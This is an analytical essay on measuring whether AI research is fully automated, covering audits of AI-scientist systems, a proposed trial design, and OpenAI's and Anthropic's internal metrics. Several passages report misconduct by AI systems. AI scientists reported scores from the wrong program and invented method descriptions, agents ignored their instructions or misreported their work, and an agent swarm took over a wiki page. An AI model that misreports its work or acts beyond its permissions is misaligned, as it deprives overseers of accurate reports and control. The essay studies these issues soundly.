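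The failures have very different causes. In four papers by The AI Scientist-v2, the reported score came from a different version of the program than the one submitted. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. AutoResearchClaw lost marks partly because some of its programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them, which is a packaging error rather than a false claim. The mismatches between the methods its papers described and the programs themselves are more serious. The part of the system that wrote the paper had no access to the program's workings, so it made up a plausible description.

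The AI Scientist-v2 was built for machine-learning experiments, and Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of its instructions to make it attempt these problems. They attribute most of its rule-breaking to this poor fit and advise against comparing it with the other systems on rules or methods. Of the other systems' 45 papers, only 1 broke the rules, but 25 misdescribed their method.

ScientistOne did far better because it ties each claim to a source as it writes and checks the draft before release. Its designers also wrote the audit, so they knew what it would test. Even so, the results suggest that better record-keeping can prevent much of the misreporting. The system's one paper that didn't match its code described a search guided by a language model, but the code contained none.

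The audit has no comparison with human researchers, who also make false claims in papers. Meng and colleagues, for example, write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems. Their own results contradict this. On the cloud problem, where lower scores are better, the experts scored 626, AutoResearchClaw 690 and AI-Researcher 734.

A paper can also pass all four checks and still be wrong. If an agent trains a model 20 times and submits the copy that happened to score highest, testing that copy again will reproduce its score. Auditors would have to retrain the model with new random seeds to find out whether the method works. The checks also don't show whether the question was worth asking or whether a person suggested the answer.

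### A trial that would test the full claim

No published trial tests whether AI can do all the work of building a better AI model. The design below, which no published trial fully meets, combines the best features of the existing trials with the criteria for a testable claim.

Before the trial starts, the organisers publish the goal, the budget and the rule for success. A suitable goal is to build a model that beats its predecessor with the same amount of training compute. Outsiders write the final tests, keep them secret and use them once. The AI decides how to divide its budget between small experiments and the final training run, since that decision is part of the research. An extra day like the one in the shadow evaluations would break the rules, even if it looked harmless, because somebody granted it after seeing a disappointing draft.

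From then on, people can read the logs and stop the trial, but they can't send instructions, edit files or approve results. Technicians may replace broken machines under rules written beforehand, and the system records every visit. If people have to repair the agent's software, the attempt counts as a failure and a new one starts from the beginning with the repaired version.

InnovationEval gave its agents no internet access, which kept them from reading the literature that any researcher would use. The shadow evaluations allowed internet access, which lets an agent find new papers or ask people for help. A frozen library of everything published before the start date would avoid both problems.

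The organisers keep every attempt, including trial runs and abandoned projects. METR (2026) observes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are hard to generalise from because they are biased towards successes. The agent may choose among its own training runs, as researchers do, but it must make its final choice before anyone uses the secret tests. An independent team then trains a model from the winning recipe with new random seeds. Tools such as the one in *Beyond the Text* (2026), which inspects and runs an agent's code, could check the accompanying report.

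The product has to be a successor model because a trial that ends in a paper can leave out much of the work on Epoch AI's task list, such as looking after hardware. A model is also easier to judge than a paper. Africa and Nguyen had to give an opinion, whereas a successor can be compared with its predecessor on the secret tests.

A second team, of people using the same AI, gets the same goal, library and compute, which makes the trial a real test of the thought experiment about dismissing the staff. Without this comparison, a modest result such as Sol's 15% is hard to interpret. If the team with people builds a clearly better model, people are still adding something. If it doesn't, the case that research could continue without them becomes much stronger.

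METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows one way to set up the comparison. METR randomly assigned people to speed up the same training program with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes it less likely that the better researchers all end up in one group. Both teams also need enough time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had 28 experienced researchers compete with AI, but gave them at most eight hours each, which is very little for developing a new method.

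Finally, the trial needs repeating. Five successes out of five would be far more convincing than one, but would leave some doubt about the system's reliability. A system that succeeds only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

A success would be stronger evidence for full automation than a failure would be against it, because a team with better software might succeed with the same model the next month. Two-thirds of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed thought that limits in the scaffold, the software around the model, might explain a failed run.

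### Time, money and size

The trial should last about as long as a company takes to develop a new model, because some weaknesses appear only over time. The shadow-evaluation agents acknowledged their instructions at first and ignored them days later. But more time won't necessarily improve a weak agent's results. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the same agent did better on the papers it spent longer on.

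Cost is the main obstacle to these trials. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent ten hours on one chip. InnovationEval allowed 3,000 GPU-hours, and OpenRSI, an open research project, is preparing tasks that need between about 5,800 and 20,900 per run. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, one run of the largest task would cost around $52,000. If a frontier model needed 100,000 chips for 90 days, the final training run alone would take 216 million GPU-hours and cost $540 million. Repeating the trial five times with two teams would require ten such runs, at a cost of $5.4 billion.

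Using small models makes a trial cheaper, but it also changes what the trial shows. When an agent that runs on a frontier model trains a small model, it isn't building a successor to the model it runs on. A small model could try to build its own successor, but it may be too weak a researcher, and its failure would then be weak evidence about stronger systems. Success at a small scale also may not carry over to frontier models.

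A cheaper approach is to run the trial at several model sizes, each ten times larger than the last, and compare AI alone with the mixed team of humans and AI at each size. If AI alone keeps up throughout, it is more reasonable to extend the result to frontier models. If it falls further behind as the models grow, success with small models is a poor guide to results at the frontier.

### The danger of running it at the frontier

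Excluding the people who would normally notice and correct problems makes the trial informative, but also dangerous. A trial at the frontier wastes money if it fails, but if it succeeds, its organisers are left with an unusually capable model whose design no person followed as it was developed.

Some precautions don't weaken the experiment. The agents can work on a sealed network, and the organisers can lock the new model away until others have examined it for safety. Observers can be able to stop the trial at any time, as long as a stop ends the attempt and they can't use it to steer the research. But an observer who can't follow the work may not know when to stop the trial, and a company that has spent half a billion dollars has a strong reason to let it finish.

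Running the trial a generation or two behind the frontier would be safer, since the product would be no more capable than models that already exist. But the agents may know how people built those models, just as GPT-6 Astra probably knew about SDPO. A company could reduce this risk by choosing an old model whose recipe it never published and keeping its internal documents out of the agents' training data.

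## What AI companies report about their own automation

Outsiders ran most of the trials described so far. Whether AI has taken over research at frontier AI companies depends on what their staff and agents do, and only the companies have those records. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures from their records, and neither company says that people have become unnecessary. The figures are still worth examining closely because a future claim of full automation would probably rely on the same kinds of measures.

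Ideally, a measure would have a known value under full automation, so that readers could see how far away full automation is. Most published measures lack such a value.

| Measure | Reported figure | Judged by | Value under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, interventions | In over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks | An AI classifier | 0% |
| OpenAI, agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Usage records | None in particular |
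| OpenAI, spending on agents | Over $600 a day for the median researcher | Usage records | None in particular |
| OpenAI, planning | A minimal share of agents' output | OpenAI's sorting of the output | Unclear, perhaps still small |
| Anthropic, code share | Over 80% by Claude | Software that traces authorship | 100%, but people could still be essential |
| Anthropic, code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | Code records | None in particular |
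| Anthropic, staff survey | 4 times as much output | The staff themselves | None in particular |
| Anthropic, automation index | 26% led by Claude, 0% fully autonomous | Claude | 100% fully autonomous |

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced a research intern, basing the announcement on its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate. A system that completes 20% of these tasks meets it, as does one that completes 95%, but researchers could hand over far more work to the second.

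OpenAI's evidence on reliability comes from its researchers' everyday use of coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But over the latest six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

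That is the most useful number OpenAI published for judging full automation, because agents would rarely complete a project made up of many such tasks without help. The few-day tasks in the definition of the intern are even longer, and OpenAI finds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

The count is rough, though. A researcher may step in to state a preference rather than because the work needs help, so some interventions were probably unnecessary. But OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well include the research that calls for the most judgement. A session with no interventions still began with a researcher's request, so even a rate of 0% would not establish who had chosen the tasks.

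OpenAI also reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical-support channel also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Technical support is only a small part of research, but these declines are good evidence that agents replaced human work, because researchers asked colleagues for help less often. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but this is harder to interpret because OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown a great deal.

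All of these figures describe the research organisation as a whole. Verifying a claim about one model requires a record of how that model was developed, which OpenAI's September report doesn't include. It doesn't mention GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, or what part, if any, GPT-5.6 Sol had in post-training it. A documented case of one model post-training another would bear more directly on full automation than any total of agent hours. But "Sol post-trained Luna" could describe Sol inventing the training method or only launching jobs from a script that people wrote. Distinguishing between these cases would require a full record of the human contributions.

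### What an hour of agent time is worth

In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and points out that it adds up the hours of agents running at the same time, including helpers that other agents start, so it doesn't mean that an agent did three days of a researcher's work in one day.

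An hour of agent work can produce much more or much less than an hour of human work. Claude took two hours to trace Anthropic's crashing training jobs to a debugging setting, which would have taken a person two or three days, so each agent-hour replaced roughly ten human ones. But an agent that watches a training run all night may replace a person who would have checked a graph twice, and six hours spent on a dead end count toward total agent hours even though they may contribute nothing to the research.

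Suppose agents run for *A* hours per human hour, a share *u* of that time is useful, and a person would need *r* hours to do what an agent does in one useful hour. For each hour that people work, the agents then do the equivalent of

*A* × *u* × *r*

hours of human labour. OpenAI's figure gives *A* = 3.1. If half the time is useful and agents work at half a person's speed, the result is about 0.8, and the agents do less than the staff. If half the time is useful and agents are eight times as fast as a person, the result is 12.4. OpenAI published neither *u* nor *r*, so both cases fit its figure.

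No ratio of agent-hours to human hours would indicate full automation. The ratio grows without limit as human hours approach zero, but it also grows if every researcher leaves another agent running overnight. A laboratory with a thousand agent-hours per human hour could still depend on one person to make all the important decisions.

Anthropic's ratio is higher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary of the study on a Korean developer forum, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. The companies may not count the same hours, so these figures don't show that Anthropic is six times ahead of OpenAI. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) highlights the study's finding that agents spend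 about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. If the ratios include that waiting time, agents were active for only about 3.8 hours per employee hour in the research organisation and 1.2 across the company.

How much agents wait for people is more informative than the ratio, since agents that did all the work alone would never wait for a person. But it can overstate how much they depend on people, because anyone who runs five agents at once will keep most of them waiting, and the person's reply may be just "go on".

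Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that staff now spend 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%. Some of that time presumably goes to drudgery that better software will remove. Some may go to checking that keeps bad results out of the next model, and the research still depends on people for that checking.

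Spending is also a poor measure of automation. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model time a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. That is at least $150,000 and $1.75 million over a year of 250 working days. These figures are based on what a customer would pay, not OpenAI's own costs. They show that OpenAI is willing to devote a lot of compute to agents and that some researchers rely on them far more than others. But a price cut would lower spending without changing the research, and an agent that kept repeating its mistakes would raise it.

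### Why planning takes up so little of the output

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the categories of Epoch AI's task list. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

OpenAI states separately that people set its priorities, so AI probably makes few of the big decisions there. The small share of text devoted to planning is poor evidence for this. OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and decisions don't take many. If a fully automated laboratory used 2,000 tokens to decide on an experiment and two million to build, run and debug it, planning would make up about 0.1% of its output. Planning's share could also rise because agents wrote long strategy papers that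 nobody followed.

Counting decisions would be better. A company could list every experiment that used more than a certain amount of compute in a given month, and record whether a person or an AI system proposed it, what the alternatives were, and who chose among them. Under full automation, people would have made none of those choices.

### Anthropic's code and its staff's estimates

Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because the software that traces authorship misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining code includes files that other programs generated. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental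 code.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Together the two figures suggest that 80% is too low. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024 (0.2 × 8 = 1.6). Engineers who now mostly direct and review are very unlikely to be writing more code themselves than they did then, so a good part of that 20% probably isn't theirs.

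The share could reach 100% without making research fully automated. An architect lays no bricks, but the building still depends on the architect.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they didn't bring its research forward by four years.

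The October study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that adopters added much more code. The engineers had not adopted agents at random, so the adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways. The extra code doesn't seem to be mostly worthless. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that engineers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than code written by people.

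The fourfold gain comes from a survey of 130 research staff in March 2026. Anthropic asked how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's employees had reported a gain of 50%. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It is also hard for anyone to estimate what they would have produced in the same month without AI.

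Even if the median is right, the people it describes are still needed. Someone who produces four times as much in the same hours spends a quarter as long on each piece of work. Under full automation, that time would fall to zero and the multiplier would be undefined.

Anthropic also publishes a success rate for Claude Code sessions, as judged by a Claude model. A session succeeds if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's, so the two don't show that Anthropic's agents need less help. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person. Each company also uses its own AI judge, and one company's staff may give their agents harder work than the other's.

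### How Anthropic's automation index works

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, is an attempt to measure all of the company's AI research at once. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model rated each kind from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

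As of August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February. This is level 4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or above, and none was at level 5, full autonomy.

The sample depends on what people and agents write down. The index could be too low if the sample misses jobs that agents do every night without anyone mentioning them, or too high if it misses research directions that two people settle in a corridor.

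The weighting matters as much as the sample, and IT之家's account doesn't give it. Suppose AI leads nine out of ten categories, but the tenth takes up 55% of the staff's time. AI then leads 90% of the work if every category counts equally, but 45% if categories are weighted by hours. Weighting by hours also has the drawback that a task loses its weight in the index when AI takes it over, because it stops using human hours. No choice of weights is obviously right, but a company that changed them between two reports could show a trend even if the work hadn't changed.

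Claude did both the investigating and the rating. The rating model may catch the investigating model's careless mistakes, but it probably shares many of its blind spots. Agents also write some of the records that the rating model reads, and agents have been caught misreporting their own work in trials. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean account, lists what outside verification would require: a method common to all companies, and a check of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic describes the measures as prototypes. It could learn a lot fairly cheaply by asking people who know the work to rate a few hundred random tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

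The 0% at level 5 is more trustworthy than the 26% at level 4. If Claude is inclined to give itself too much credit, it should overstate how much work is autonomous, yet it placed nothing at level 5. This doesn't show that Claude never finishes a task by itself. The most detailed categories have about 40 sampled tasks each, and a category might not reach level 5 if a person helped with just one of them. But full automation would require level 5 in every category, and by Anthropic's own measure, none of the company's work has reached it.

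The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks explosive partly because such an index can climb faster even when AI advances at a steady pace. Suppose the degree to which AI has taken over each task follows a bell curve, and Claude "leads" a task once that degree passes a fixed threshold. Raising the share of tasks above the threshold from 1% to 26% takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. A second shift of the same size would raise it to about 85%. The index would gain 25 points in the first period and 59 in the second, although AI had advanced equally in both. A steep rise over the next year would therefore not show that automation was speeding up.

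It is also unclear how much the supervision at level 4 contributes. 박정환 reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on a single platform at Anthropic in August. Monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them reached a human reviewer. Those reviewers look for dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but people can evidently read very little of what the agents do. If research supervision is equally limited, some of the work in the 26% may depend on people less than its rating implies. Checking this would require Anthropic to report how often supervisors changed something and whether the change mattered.

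Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly. Later figures will be much easier to interpret if the company keeps the method fixed, or recalculates the earlier months' figures whenever it changes the method.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Companies that sell AI agents benefit when their own staff appear to get a lot of work out of those agents. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about its business that explains how customers come to spend more as models improve. A company that seems close to automating research may also attract investors and recruits. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's October study, which came out when the company was expected to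 list its shares as soon as November. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote of OpenAI's interest in recursive self-improvement, "I think it's their new AGI", comparing it to artificial general intelligence, the industry's older and vaguer goal.

Anthropic also has a political reason to report a rapid rise in automation. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that the index appeared days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A rapid rise makes that proposal look more urgent.

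Safety commitments, by contrast, give companies a reason to understate their automation. OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model reaches its Critical level, so admitting that one had would oblige it to stop. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. It would be awkward for Anthropic to then announce that people no longer contributed anything. Regulators might also respond to such an announcement with new restrictions.

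Outside reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic in the direction these incentives would predict. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Neither disagreement shows that Anthropic distorted its figures, but when the evidence is ambiguous, a company can honestly reach the conclusion that suits it.

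Google's reported finding that Gemini 4 Argon is below both of the company's thresholds gives outsiders even less information, since they can't tell whether the model is slightly or far below them.

The two sets of incentives affect different numbers, so they don't cancel out. A company can truthfully advertise its agents' hours to customers and stress human control to regulators. A reader can check whether it uses the same definitions for both audiences. If agents do "most of the research" in a sales presentation but only "assist" in a safety report, at least one description is misleading.

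Much of what the companies published is unflattering, which is a good argument against dismissing it as marketing. OpenAI disclosed how often its agents need help and warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures. Anthropic called its eightfold figure an overstatement and reported no fully autonomous work. A company that wanted the public to believe it had automated research would be unlikely to release these numbers. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement in candidates, which would be odd if the company expected to do without human judgement soon.

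The reply is less convincing about the size of the gains. A company loses little by admitting that people are still in charge when its customers want productivity and its regulators want control. Companies also decide what to leave out, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Fortune reported that, days before OpenAI's September post, evidence emerged that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement. Such a law would also have to set the definitions and reporting dates, or companies could still choose the measures and dates that suited them.

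## Whether faster progress is evidence of full automation

Even if a company keeps its records secret, outsiders can see how good the models it sells are, so they might try to detect full automation from a jump in the pace of progress. Research without people should go much faster, because AI systems don't sleep and can run in thousands of copies. Progress did speed up on some measures in 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it has reached full automation.

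### Pretraining loss and compute efficiency

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants AI companies to adopt it as a common measure. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". Averaged over a long text, this gives

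loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Researchers also call this figure log-perplexity.

Compute efficiency measures how much less compute a new method needs for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company might calculate it. The company trains one model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the efficiency gain is

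10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

Some methods work better in larger training runs, so part of this gain may come from the extra compute. The company can check this by training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 amount of compute. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

A standard scaling law connects the two measures:

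loss = *E* + *A* × (*C* × *e*)^(−α)

Here *C* is the training compute, *e* is compute efficiency, *E* is the floor on the loss, and *A* and α are constants. Doubling the compute has the same effect as doubling the efficiency, so a loss curve alone can't show whether a company found better methods or bought more chips.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability these models gave the correct token thus rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.7, and thinks an "avalanche" of advances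 in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots these losses against the models' release dates and fits two joined straight lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The change is striking because, under the scaling law, if compute and efficiency grow at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly as it nears the floor.

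The figure of seven is rough because it rests on only thirteen models over four years, so one or two unusual models could change both slopes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

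The author also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and early progress would look slower than it was. That could inflate the ratio between the slopes, but it can't explain a break in 2026. A change in training data might explain the break. If OpenAI began training its models on much more code, they would get better at predicting code without necessarily improving as much at anything else.

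Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out when publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in December, so a sevenfold change in the loss does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

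In 2026 the discrepancy went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability show no break corresponding to the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. An observer could therefore find or miss an acceleration depending on the measure.

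### A backlog of human ideas

The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then released a model called Spud around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated, and used compute it already had for several larger runs.

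A backlog of unused ideas can look like an acceleration in research once the ideas are put to use. Suppose each year's new ideas would reduce the loss by 0.04, but a fault keeps them out of the company's models for three years. Once the company fixes the fault, the loss falls by 0.16 in the fourth year: 0.12 from the backlog and 0.04 from that year's ideas. That is almost exactly the slope METR found after the break, even though the research in this example continued at the same pace throughout.

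OpenAI's curve fits this account fairly well. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. gw doesn't claim the account is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. A backlog of old ideas would eventually run out, so if the loss keeps falling at the new rate for another two years, this explanation will be much less plausible.

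Earlier accelerations had causes other than full automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

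In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the same change reached different companies at different times. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when its agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and many people credited its coding agents. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The similar size of the two jumps makes this explanation worth taking seriously, but doesn't rule out a contribution from the agents.

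### Why pace can't identify automation

Even if AI caused all of an acceleration, the pace wouldn't show how much work people still did. If AI does 95% of the work 20 times as fast as people did, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/20) ≈ 10.3

Research goes about ten times faster, yet people still do 5% of the original work, and nothing gets finished without them.

Suppose the pace then doubles to 20 times the original. AI may have taken over the last 5% of the work at the same speed as the rest. Or AI may have become so fast that its part takes almost no time, while people do what they did before. Both cases give a speed-up of 20, so an outsider who measured the pace perfectly couldn't tell whether people were still doing part of the work.

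If AI alone makes research *S* times faster, its share of the original work is between 1 − 1/*S* and 100%. A doubled pace implies a share of at least 50%, and a tenfold pace at least 90%. The upper limit is always 100% because AI could be doing all the work at exactly *S* times the human speed.

Full automation might also bring no speed-up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent waiting for experiments to run and 20 on human work. If AI does the human work instantly, the project takes 80 days, which is only 1.25 times faster. If AI also chooses experiments less well and needs a quarter more of them, the waiting time rises to 100 days, and the fully automated project takes as long as the original.

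Forecasters have doubted that capable AI researchers would guarantee much faster progress. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20.5%, and skilled forecasters 18%, to a threefold acceleration if AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects.

Anthropic is a real example of fast progress without full automation. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold in its safety policy, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But Anthropic's index showed no fully autonomous work in August.

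### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to isolate AI's contribution to Anthropic's pace. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They started from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the pace at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiplications, 80% of a doubling is

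2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The uncertainty is large because METR wouldn't have been surprised by a pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With AI's share still at 80%, the same calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4. The estimate therefore reinterprets METR's assessment rather than independently confirming it.

A speed-up of 1.7 was still a surprise. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given it a probability below 4% for November 2026. After this surprise, all the forecasters concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. This is close to what Planned Obsolescence calls parity, and people might still contribute a great deal at that point.

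The dates depend heavily on the method. With the 1.7 figure as an input, the group's main model gave a median date of February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 moved that date later. Extrapolating from staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's automation index gave late 2027. The late 2027 estimate is weak support because the index can steepen even while AI improves at a constant rate. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions.

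### Whether compute or people set the pace

Economists and forecasters who doubt that AI labour alone can keep accelerating research point to experiments, which need compute however fast AI writes the code. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Labour" includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they can use more compute, which gives a company good reason to buy it. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If a fifth of the overall acceleration has other causes, as METR guessed, labour's share falls to 0.8 × 55%, or 44%. That fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. On the AI Futures Project's scale,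 a share of one-half would reduce the 1.7 to about 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. But Tadepalli's objection is about compute for experiments. The dispute is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because its agents could use it, then AI was also indirectly responsible for the acceleration that came from that compute.

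Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the more extreme claims that compute limits progress, because extra labour had already sped up progress a lot. But compute may become the limit later, when AI has done more of the work and most of what remains is experiments. Davidson has always found this version of the argument the most plausible, and the doubling is little evidence against it.

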